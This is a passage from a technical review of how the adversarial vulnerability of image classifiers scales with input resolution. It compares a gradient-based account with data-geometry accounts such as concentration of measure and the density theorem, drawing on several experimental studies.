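Attempts to recover training images from a network's weights give indirect evidence that the weights retain part of their initial values after ordinary training. The recovery method relies on the trained weights being close to a combination of training inputs. An earlier version worked only when the first layer started with unusually small weights. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), adding weight decay made recovery possible for networks with standard initial weights, as would be expected if weight decay removed most of what remained of the initial values.

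Other evidence suggests that unused directions are not the whole explanation. If they were, reducing images to their main directions of variation should make networks robust, but Haldar and colleagues cite earlier tests in which it did not. Unused directions also make it hard to explain the CIFAR-10 networks in the enlarged-image experiments, whose gradients grew like √d even though the copied pixels had no weights of their own.

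In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), removing seven particular directions from perturbations of a 784-value input eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions had almost no effect. The residue account also predicts a few dominant directions, because the leftover weights of many neurons combine into a single direction that works for every image, so this result does not show whether that account is correct. It would be more informative to measure how much real images vary along those seven directions and to test whether smaller initial weights make the network less sensitive to them.

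## Experiments with images of higher native resolution

Copied pixels contain no new information, so they can't improve the best robustness per pixel that a classifier could achieve. But a photograph taken at a higher resolution shows finer detail, which might help a classifier separate the classes by a wider margin. If the margin grew like √d, it would cancel the growth in vulnerability that the square-root law predicts. In practice, networks became easier to fool per pixel as resolution rose, both in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who thought that higher resolution should intuitively help image classification, and in a much larger study from 2026. The size of the effect varied widely between networks and data sets.

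### Twelve classes from ImageNet

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into a 12-class data set of about 80,000 colour images, each 256 pixels a side. They then shrank the images, instead of enlarging them as with CIFAR-10, and trained separate networks at each size with several strengths of PGD training. Vulnerability to perturbations with a fixed per-pixel limit rose with the input dimension d much as it had on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, even though the larger images here contained real detail.

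On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, PGD training had only removed the disadvantage of larger images. But on the ImageNet subset, PGD-trained networks achieved a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness with full-size images than with shrunken copies.

As with images enlarged by copying pixels, a network for full-size images could match one for small images by first averaging blocks of pixels. PGD-trained networks did better on full-size images than on small ones, so they must have used some of the fine detail in a way that holds up under attack. The attacks were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range, and the result might not hold for common attack sizes such as 8/255.

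### Three data sets at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger test with three data sets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. The researchers used bilinear interpolation to shrink every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the input dimension d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000.

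The experiments used four networks at each image size. Three were the convolutional networks MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet50. The fourth combined a small trainable classifier with the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. Each network came in four versions. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, one applied JPEG compression to images before classifying them, and one applied an AI denoiser instead. With three data sets and four image sizes, that made 192 trained networks, each used with images of only one size.

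The researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network on each image, whereas most robustness tests fix a maximum perturbation size and count how many images are still classified correctly. The attack was a form of PGD with an L2 limit too large to have any effect. It took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped as soon as the label became wrong. The researchers then recorded the MSE that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

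The table gives this MSE, in millionths, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Data set | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

Measured in steps of 1/255, the root-mean-square change per value fell from 6.6 to 1.7 on VegSeed and from 2.2 to 0.4 on ResynthDB. An adversarially trained network was the most robust in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels, where CLIP with JPEG compression did best.

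On Food-30 and ResynthDB, the MSE fell from one size to the next in 94 of 96 comparisons, three for each of the 32 combinations of data set, network and defence. One exception was a rise of 9%, and the other was too small to matter.

Networks with larger input images still usually had better clean accuracy, so they could classify more images correctly under very weak attacks. They lost this lead as the attacks got stronger.

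Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, need larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but they also got easier as images grew. At 64 pixels, they needed about 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted attacks, averaged over target classes. At 400 pixels, this ratio was 2.2 on VegSeed, 2.6 on Food-30 and 3.9 on ResynthDB.

### Comparison with the square-root law

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not compare their results with the square-root law. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses their figures.

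Let M be the margin and G the L2 norm of the gradient of the margin. If the network is roughly linear over the distance of the attack, the label changes at an L2 distance of M/G, which gives

MSE = (M/G)² / d

Under the square-root law, G does not depend on d. If M doesn't either, the MSE is proportional to 1/d. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies d by (400/64)² ≈ 39, so the MSE should fall about 39-fold.

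The other two ways for weights to scale lead to very different results. If typical gradient entries shrink like 1/d, G falls like 1/√d and the MSE stays the same. If the entries stay the same size, as in the 2014 argument, G grows like √d and the MSE falls by a factor of 39², or about 1,500.

The next table shows the undefended networks, with the MSE again in millionths. The last column gives the L2 distance at 400 pixels as a multiple of the distance at 64 pixels.

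| Data set and network | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Fall | Relative L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root law, constant margin | – | – | 39-fold | 1.0 |
| Food-30, MobileNet | 12.5 | 0.449 | 28-fold | 1.2 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 8-fold | 2.2 |
| Food-30, EfficientNet | 11.5 | 0.845 | 14-fold | 1.7 |
| Food-30, CLIP | 3.99 | 0.612 | 7-fold | 2.4 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet | 7.50 | 0.0812 | 92-fold | 0.65 |
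| ResynthDB, ResNet50 | 6.93 | 0.0526 | 132-fold | 0.54 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 6.36 | 0.758 | 8-fold | 2.2 |
| ResynthDB, CLIP | 1.29 | 0.0494 | 26-fold | 1.2 |

The law is right to an order of magnitude, since the geometric mean of the eight falls is 22, but it does not predict individual networks well. The results fit neither constant robustness per pixel nor the 1,500-fold fall that constant weights would imply.

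The defended networks show a similar pattern. On Food-30, robustness fell by less than the law predicts for all 16 combinations of network and defence, by factors of 5 to 28. On ResynthDB, it fell by a factor of 39 or more for every version of MobileNet and ResNet50, up to 342 for the adversarially trained MobileNet, and by factors of 6 to 26 for every version of EfficientNet and CLIP. So d alone is a poor guide to how much robustness a network loses.

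A fall of less than 39-fold means M/G grew with image size. Finer detail may have widened the margins, or the gradients may have shrunk. The study reports distortions and success rates rather than margins and gradients, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Gradients may also be smaller because MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet50 all end by averaging over every position in their last feature map. ResNet50 shrinks an image 32-fold on each side before this step, so it averages 4 positions for a 64-pixel image and 169 for a 400-pixel one. By the earlier calculation for average pooling, this would reduce G by a factor of 6.5 in an untrained network and cancel nearly all of the dependence on d. But that calculation doesn't cover residual networks, and training greatly increased the gradients of pooled networks on CIFAR-10. The 39-fold figure is therefore a useful reference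 point for these networks, but not a strict consequence of the theorem.

Many of these perturbations are also too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. For the undefended networks on Food-30 and ResynthDB, the root-mean-square change was below one step of 1/255 even at 64 pixels. For ResNet50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, it was 0.06 of a step. If the perturbation is spread fairly evenly, rounding to 8 bits would erase nearly all of it. The figures are therefore a better description of the distance to the decision boundary than of a practical attack on a saved image.

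### What else changes with image size

The larger images had more pixels and also contained detail that shrinking had removed from the smaller ones. This detail may matter most on ResynthDB, where a classifier can identify a generator from faint traces it leaves in its pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect of dimension may be stronger when classification relies on weak cues like these.

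The undefended ResNet50's result on ResynthDB supports this idea. Its MSE fell 23-fold between 128 and 256 pixels, although d only quadrupled. Even constant weights would give only a 16-fold fall, so something besides d must have changed. At 256 pixels, the network may have started using fine patterns that help on clean images but are easy to erase or imitate.

Pretraining is another possible cause. The researchers fine-tuned the convolutional networks from ImageNet weights at each image size. ImageNet networks commonly train on images of about 224 × 224 pixels. Objects in a 64-pixel image span far fewer pixels than those the filters first learned to recognise, so the 64-pixel networks probably had to change more during fine-tuning. This might have made them more or less robust.

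The adversarial training may also have been weaker for larger images. It used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step has a fixed L2 length, as in standard L2 attacks, a training perturbation can't be longer than 2. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length changes each input value by 4.6/255 at 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400. Some of the fall in the adversarially trained networks could therefore come from a training attack that wasn't scaled up with the images.

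This could help explain why the result looks less favourable than the one from the 12-class ImageNet subset. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained against per-pixel perturbations at many strengths and compared networks with equal clean accuracy. The 2026 study used one training setting and did not match clean accuracy. Both studies found that larger images are easier to attack per pixel after ordinary training, and they differ mainly on how well adversarial training compensates for this.

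Differences in accuracy also affect which images count, because the 90% figure covers only images that the network classified correctly. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% at 64 pixels to 80% at 400, and the newly correct images are all very easy to fool. They would lower the figure only slightly, because the attacker would still need to fool 87% of the originally correct images instead of 90%. That shift is unlikely to explain a sixfold fall. A cleaner comparison would use only images that the networks classify correctly at every size.

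PGD gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because it can take an indirect route to the decision boundary. The researchers tuned its step size to keep the distortion small, but the tuning may have worked better at some image sizes than others. For uneven tuning to explain the whole sixfold fall in MSE on Food-30, the perturbations found at 64 pixels would have to be about 2.4 times longer than necessary, and those at 400 pixels close to optimal. That seems unlikely, but a second kind of attack would be a useful check.

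The test sets were fairly small, with 450 images for VegSeed, 1,500 for Food-30 and about 1,740 for ResynthDB. The 90% figure depends on the hardest tenth of the correctly classified images, which is at most 45 images for VegSeed. Sampling error could change individual numbers, but it would not make the results differ in the same direction in nearly every comparison.

The lack of repeated training runs is a bigger problem for the exact factors. Each combination has only one network, and chance differences between runs could be large. For the adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB, the MSE fell 24-fold between 256 and 400 pixels while d rose only 2.4-fold. That drop accounts for most of the difference between this network's 342-fold fall and the smaller falls elsewhere, and a second run might not reproduce it.

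### A network whose input size never changes

The CLIP networks are an exception because CLIP's encoder accepts only 224 × 224 images. The researchers resized every picture to that size, whether it started at 64 pixels or 400, so the frozen encoder always received 150,528 values. The MSE needed to fool the undefended CLIP networks still fell 7-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB as native resolution increased.

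The interpretation depends on whether the attacker perturbs the image before or after this resizing. The study doesn't explicitly state the order, but its definition of the MSE suggests that the attack comes first, because the formula compares images at their original size, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1.

If the attack comes before the resizing, the number of values the attacker controls rises from 12,288 to 480,000. An attacker who changes a 64-pixel image can produce only smooth patterns once the image is enlarged to 224 pixels. This restriction disappears as the original image approaches 224 pixels, so we expect attacks to get easier up to that point. The earlier experiment on detecting unfamiliar images showed the same effect when the attacker could change only a small image.

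Above 224 pixels, control over additional pixels should help the attacker much less. If resizing averages neighbouring pixels, it does not increase the root-mean-square size of the attacker's changes, so a larger picture does not reduce the MSE needed to produce a given pattern at the encoder's input. Resizing methods that give some pixels more weight than others would allow a modestly lower MSE. Yet between 256 and 400 pixels, the MSE fell 1.8-fold on Food-30 and 2.6-fold on ResynthDB. Sharper pictures or the retrained classifier on top of CLIP probably explain most of that drop.

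If the attack comes after the resizing, the attacker controls 150,528 values at every image size, so d has no effect. The whole fall would then have to come from sharper images and the retrained classifier.

In both cases, robustness per pixel fell substantially without any change in the network's input dimension. This weakens the case for attributing the similar falls in the other three networks to d. A better control would be to shrink photographs to 64 pixels, enlarge them back to 400, and train separate networks on these blurred copies and on the sharp originals. Both sets would have the same d, so any difference between the networks would come from the detail in the pictures.

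### Changing the resolution only at test time

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* adversarially trained networks on 224 × 224 photographs, then tested them at other resolutions without further training. All eight networks with reported figures were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over 224 pixels at a budget of 4/255. This seems to contradict the trend, since one might expect robustness to fall at higher resolutions, where a fixed per-pixel budget allows more total change to the image.

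The table shows accuracy at several budgets for the most robust network, a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B with a modified first stage.

| Per-pixel budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
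| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Much of the gain comes from better clean accuracy. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under attack. At 4/255, this share is 74% at 224 pixels and 73% at 320. At 8/255, it falls from 40% to 36%. The attack is therefore stronger at higher resolution, but the effect is small and appears mainly at large budgets. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* concludes from the raw figures that, at larger budgets, higher resolution helps the attacker more than it helps clean accuracy.

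The square-root law does not predict a large effect here, because it compares networks with weights suited to their own input size. ConvNeXt-B has the same weights at every test resolution and ends by averaging over all positions. A larger image has more positions, so each one has less influence on the score. Typical gradient entries should then shrink roughly like 1/d, as they do for average brightness, and the L1 norm need not grow. The experiment shows that a suitable network can accept a larger image with little loss of robustness, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained at the larger size.

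The same paper also varied weight decay, which had removed the effect of dimension in the experiments on enlarged MNIST digits. For a smaller ConvNeXt at 224 pixels and a budget of 4/255, raising the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced accuracy under attack from 47.5% to 27.5%, while lowering it to 0.005 made almost no difference. The test used adversarially trained networks at one resolution, so it doesn't show how weight decay interacts with d. But it suggests that simply increasing the penalty, as in the MNIST experiments, would be a poor remedy for large photographs.

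### Networks that compress images

Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, tested ten kinds of network that compress images and then reconstruct them. Attacks on these networks are meant to damage the reconstruction, since there is no label to change. Robustness was mostly consistent across images of different resolutions, shapes and content.

The main comparison used three data sets, with images of 299 × 299, 512 × 256 and 768 × 512 pixels. Across these, d varied 4.4-fold, compared with 39-fold in the 2026 classification study. Because this range was narrow and the data sets also contained different scenes, a small effect of d could easily have gone unnoticed.

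The argument that small changes add up is also weaker for compression. A classifier reduces the whole image to a few scores, so an attacker can coordinate changes across all the pixels. A compression network outputs a value for every pixel, based mostly on nearby pixels, so the number of inputs that affect each output need not grow with the image. Quality measures also average the damage over the image.

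Networks that rely on a representation of the whole image should be an exception, and they were among the most vulnerable. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that small perturbations can shift this representation and so affect the reconstruction everywhere. They acknowledge that these networks also tended to be larger, which could also explain their vulnerability. Across all the networks they tested, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the average effect of the attacks was 0.72.

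### Vision-language and language models

There is less evidence about models that take both images and text. *REVAL* (2025), a benchmark for large vision-language models, found that perception was less sensitive to image perturbations when the original image had a higher resolution. This finding comes from its tests of image corruption, which is not designed to mislead the model. In the benchmark's adversarial tests, accuracy fell when PGD images made against one model were used to attack the others.

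A model can tolerate corruption better at high resolution and still be more vulnerable to attack, because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that add up. A direct test would attack the same vision-language model at several resolutions, or versions trained for different input sizes, with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

Researchers can run a related test on language models, where they can vary how many values the attacker controls. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the activations of the first few tokens to make the model continue with an exact sequence of random tokens.

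The longest sequence that the attack could force, with a 50% success rate, followed a simple formula:

t = κfa/n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of their activation values that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different texts on which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ depends on the model. Doubling the number of controlled values therefore doubled the length of the forced output, whether the extra values came from more tokens or from a larger fraction of each token's activations.

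In Pythia-1.4B, each token has 2,048 activation values. By controlling one token's activations, an attacker could dictate about 128 output tokens, or one for every 16 values. Across five Pythia models with 512 to 2,560 values per token, the attacker needed between 15 and 24 values for each output token. This ratio varied more across model families. Phi-1 also has 2,048 values per token but required 48 for each output token, three times as many as Pythia-1.4B.

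Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing whole input tokens. Controlling each output token took about eight input tokens, whereas changing one token's activations was enough to control about 24 output tokens. The difference is much smaller when measured in bits. Each bit of output took about 8 bits of input when replacing tokens and about 22 when changing activations, counting 16 bits per activation value. Fort regards this as evidence that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the number of values an attacker controls and the number of outputs to be controlled.

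These results support the idea that more controllable inputs give an attacker more power, but they don't test the square-root law. The experiment put no limit on the size of the perturbation and measured how much output the attacker could dictate, whereas the law concerns the smallest perturbation that changes one label. As the number of inputs grows, an attacker could dictate more output even if the model became no more sensitive to a change of fixed size in each input.

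Both questions arise in vision-language models, because some of them insert an encoded image directly among the activations for the text. Fort points out that this could let an attacker manipulate activations. If a model encodes larger images as more tokens, raising the resolution may give the attacker control of more activations. But the attacker can only change them through the pixels and the image encoder, and the per-pixel budget limits how far the activations can move.

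## The rival account: the geometry of the data

Vulnerability per pixel rose with resolution in nearly all the experiments above, but the networks' gradients are only one possible reason. A second set of arguments derives the same trend from the geometry of high-dimensional space and how the data are distributed in it. These arguments apply to any classifier, so if they hold for photographs, no network or training method can fully eliminate the problem.

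### Concentration of measure

The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so when d is large, nearly every point is close to the equator and therefore to the southern half of the sphere. The table gives the share of the sphere that lies in the southern half or within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface.

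| d | Share of the sphere |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 784 | 99.7% |
| 3,072 | All but about 15 points in a billion |

The southern half is the worst case for an attacker. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, any other region covering half the sphere has at least as much of the sphere within a given distance of it. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to at most half of the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half, so nearly every point is in or near the region they cover. If cat images are spread fairly evenly over the sphere, nearly all of them are either misclassified or a short step from another label. For an image of length 1, the step is a few times 1/√d. The theorems on random networks give the same rate, so we can't tell the two accounts apart by the rate alone.

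### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where this geometry holds exactly. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. They proved that if it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z with probability μ. At d = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling this limit requires reducing the error rate to about 2 in a million.

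A ReLU network trained on 50 million points at d = 500 made no errors on 20 million test points. A PGD attack that kept each point on its own sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, these were on average 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For three quite different networks, the average distance to an error was close to the largest possible given the network's error rate.

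The theorem explains why nearly every point is close to an error even when errors are rare, but not why the errors exist. A network with squared activations learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training points. With a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the correct range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The method uses the distance between two random points on the same sphere, which is about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. So on this task, a better learning method removes the vulnerability.

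MNIST digits behave differently from the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and whose average L2 distance from a digit is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was 1.3. The network's errors were therefore much closer to the digits than they had to be, given its error rate.

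### The density theorem

Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so form a d-dimensional cube. It applies even to classifiers that make no errors on clean images. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

a random image from class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε. U_c is the maximum density of the class. It equals 1 if the class's images are uniform over the cube, and it is at least 1/v if they all lie within a share v of the cube's volume.

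Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correctly identify the exp(−2πε²) in the published theorem as a misprint for exp(−πε²). The proof shows that the share of the cube beyond the attacker's reach is at most the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z = √(2π)ε. That probability is at most exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)), which gives the corrected formula. The printed formula is false for a high-dimensional cube halved by a flat cut perpendicular to its main diagonal. About 1.0 in 10 million points are then more than 1.5 away from the lower half, but the formula allows at most 0.8 in 10 million.

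For a uniform class, the theorem's guarantee depends strongly on dimension. If the L2 budget allows a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per value, the guaranteed probability is 37% at CIFAR-10 size (ε = 0.22) and 99.99% at ImageNet size (ε = 1.52).

The guarantee is very sensitive to density, though. If a class uses only 99% of each pixel's range, its density is at least (1/0.99)^d. In high dimensions, the formula then gives no guarantee until the root-mean-square change reaches about 14/255. If the class uses half of each range, that threshold rises to 0.47 of the range from black to white.

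### Why the theorem is weak for per-pixel budgets

The same formula holds under an L-infinity budget, with ε as the per-pixel budget. The L2 guarantee gets stronger as d grows because a fixed change per pixel adds up to a larger L2 distance. But a per-pixel budget stays at 8/255 whatever the size of the image, and at that value the formula gives a negative probability even for a uniform class.

A better proof could do little about this. For example, suppose a classifier's label depends only on whether one pixel is darker than 0.5. The "dark" region fills half the cube, and an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255 can reach it from only another 3% of the cube. Changing the other pixels doesn't help the attacker, however many there are.

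This is the same sparse classifier that was an exception to the 2014 argument. The density theorem applies to every classifier, including this one, whereas the square-root law concerns networks whose gradients are spread over many pixels. The theorem therefore can't explain why per-pixel attacks on those networks get easier as d grows.

### The two accounts compared

| | Gradient account | Data-geometry account |
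|---|---|---|
| Premise about the data | Margins grow more slowly than the attacker's shift | Each class fills enough of the input space |
| Premise about the classifier | Roughly linear over the attack, with a gradient spread over many inputs | Gives the class at most half of the space; in the version with spheres, makes some errors |
| Role of gradients | They determine how far an attack moves the score | None |
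| Copied pixels | More vulnerable per pixel, unless training corrects the weights | Same best achievable robustness per pixel |
| Adversarial training | Can remove the effect of d by reducing gradients | Can help only up to a limit that the data set |
| A better learning method | Could remove the effect of d | Can't pass the limit, but can bring a classifier closer to it |

Both accounts can be true, because the data may limit the best possible classifier while gradients make actual networks fall short of that limit. Enlarging images by copying pixels separates the two most clearly, because the extra vulnerability of ordinary networks on the enlarged images can't come from the data. The success of adversarial training on those images fits both accounts, since it could have brought the networks closer to a limit that the enlargement didn't change.

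### Equal dimension, different data

Input dimension alone can't explain why CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same d. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the density of the data. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in enlarged digits than in photographs, so the digits should occupy a smaller part of the cube and have a larger U_c, which weakens the guarantee that adversarial examples exist. But the researchers didn't measure U_c for either data set. The copies of a pixel in an enlarged digit are always equal, so the set of enlarged digits has zero volume and infinite density. The theorem therefore gives no numerical prediction for them.

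The result is also consistent with the gradient account, since networks may separate the CIFAR-10 classes by smaller margins relative to their gradients. The comparison shows that the data affect vulnerability, but not that density is the reason.

### Measuring the volume of a class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the density premise by estimating how much volume each class in their three data sets occupies. For each class, they found the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then fitted a box with its sides along these directions around all the images. The volume of the box is the product of its d side lengths, and the rate λ is

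λ = −ln(volume)/d

If λ were constant, the volume would shrink exponentially with d. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

| Data set | Average class, 32 pixels | Average class, 96 pixels | Whole data set, 32 pixels | Whole data set, 96 pixels |
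|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

A class inside such a box has a maximum density of at least e^(λd). The density theorem then gives a guarantee only if the root-mean-square change per value exceeds roughly √(λ/π). For VegSeed, this threshold is 0.50 at 32 pixels and 0.96 at 96 pixels, and a change of 0.96 would turn a black image almost white. Attacks in the same study needed a change of at most 0.026 to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, so the bound is vacuous for these data.

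The measurements depend heavily on artificial images. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 input values. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 variants of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They made 60 variants per image for Food-30 and 36 for ResynthDB. But 300 photographs can differ in at most 299 directions, so the box's sides in the other 27,000 or so directions reflect the choice of filters and rotations more than the variety of real seeds. The researchers acknowledge that they used the variants as a numerical device and did not try to sample the true distribution.

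Sample size causes a second problem. With about 30,000 images per class, there were about ten images per dimension at 32 pixels but only 1.1 at 96. A box around so few images is too thin in many directions. For independent Gaussian data, random-matrix theory implies that this effect alone would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96, which would account for about a sixth of the rise for VegSeed. The true distortion could be larger because variants of the same photograph are not independent.

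These problems cast doubt on the exact rates and how fast they grow, but little doubt on the conclusion that the bound is vacuous. For the theorem to explain the attacks in this study, λ would have to be about 0.002 or less, but the smallest value for any class was 0.66.

Most of the shrinkage also appears in the figures for whole data sets, so it is largely a property of the images in general and not of individual classes. Several classes could share the same thin region, and concentration of measure could still make them vulnerable within it. Suppose ten classes divide up a cube half as wide as the full one. Their density in the full cube is enormous, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If we rescale the small cube to full size, the density is modest and the guarantee holds again, at half the distance.

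### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a small volume is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They scaled the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 perturbations of size ε, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a set of volume at most C·e^(−εd), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

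The proof removes every point within ε of the edge of the class's region, because an attacker can push such a point out. The remaining points occupy at most (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume. With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, that is about 1 part in 10³⁶, and nearly all the robustly classified images of that class have to fit inside this remaining volume.

Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure helps the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.

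The sufficient condition also requires separation between classes. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier exists with an error rate of at most δ + γ under perturbations of size ε. It gives label k to every point within ε of S_k but not of any other class's set. The theorem does not show how to learn this classifier from examples.

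The volume measurements concern only the necessary condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally intractable to check for real image distributions, but finite samples provide some evidence. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four image data sets, images from different classes were much further apart than the usual size of an attack. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class withstands any perturbation smaller than r.

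Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured concentration directly, without assuming anything about density, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong while leaving as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by using regions with a flat boundary, placed across directions in which the images vary a lot. On artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, their method gave 84.18%, compared with the exact answer of 84.13%.

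For CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 8/255, Prescott and colleagues found a region that contained about 5% of the test images, with only 6.3% either inside it or within the budget of it. The earlier method gave 18.1%. Concentration would therefore allow a classifier with 5% error to be 93.7% robust, compared with 46% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at the same budget. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on these data sets.

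This is stronger evidence than the volume measurements, because it uses real images and a per-pixel budget. But the hypothetical classifier knows the true label of every image outside the chosen region, and it may be impossible to train such a classifier. The calculation also doesn't account for where the classes lie. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential to understanding these limits, so the real limit for CIFAR-10 may be below 93.7%. Since the images are all small, the result doesn't show how the limit changes with resolution.

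### Other explanations besides gradients

If the density premise fails, the theorem no longer guarantees adversarial examples, but this does not make the gradient account true. Volume measurements involve no networks, so they can't show whether margins stay small, whether trained networks are close to linear, or whether their gradients grow like √d.

Other explanations need neither premise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes vulnerability to a shortage of training data. It proves that for any size of data set there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on clean inputs, yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. The training examples in these tasks don't reveal the robust classifier. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell,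 2018) instead emphasises the many directions that lead away from low-dimensional data. A boundary that separates the data well can still misclassify nearby points in those directions.

If higher resolution makes networks more vulnerable because they have too few examples to learn a robust rule, a larger training set should reduce the effect. More images of the same kind would make no difference if the cause is weights left over from initialization in directions that the images never use. None of the image-size experiments above varied the number of training images, so they can't show which explanation is right.
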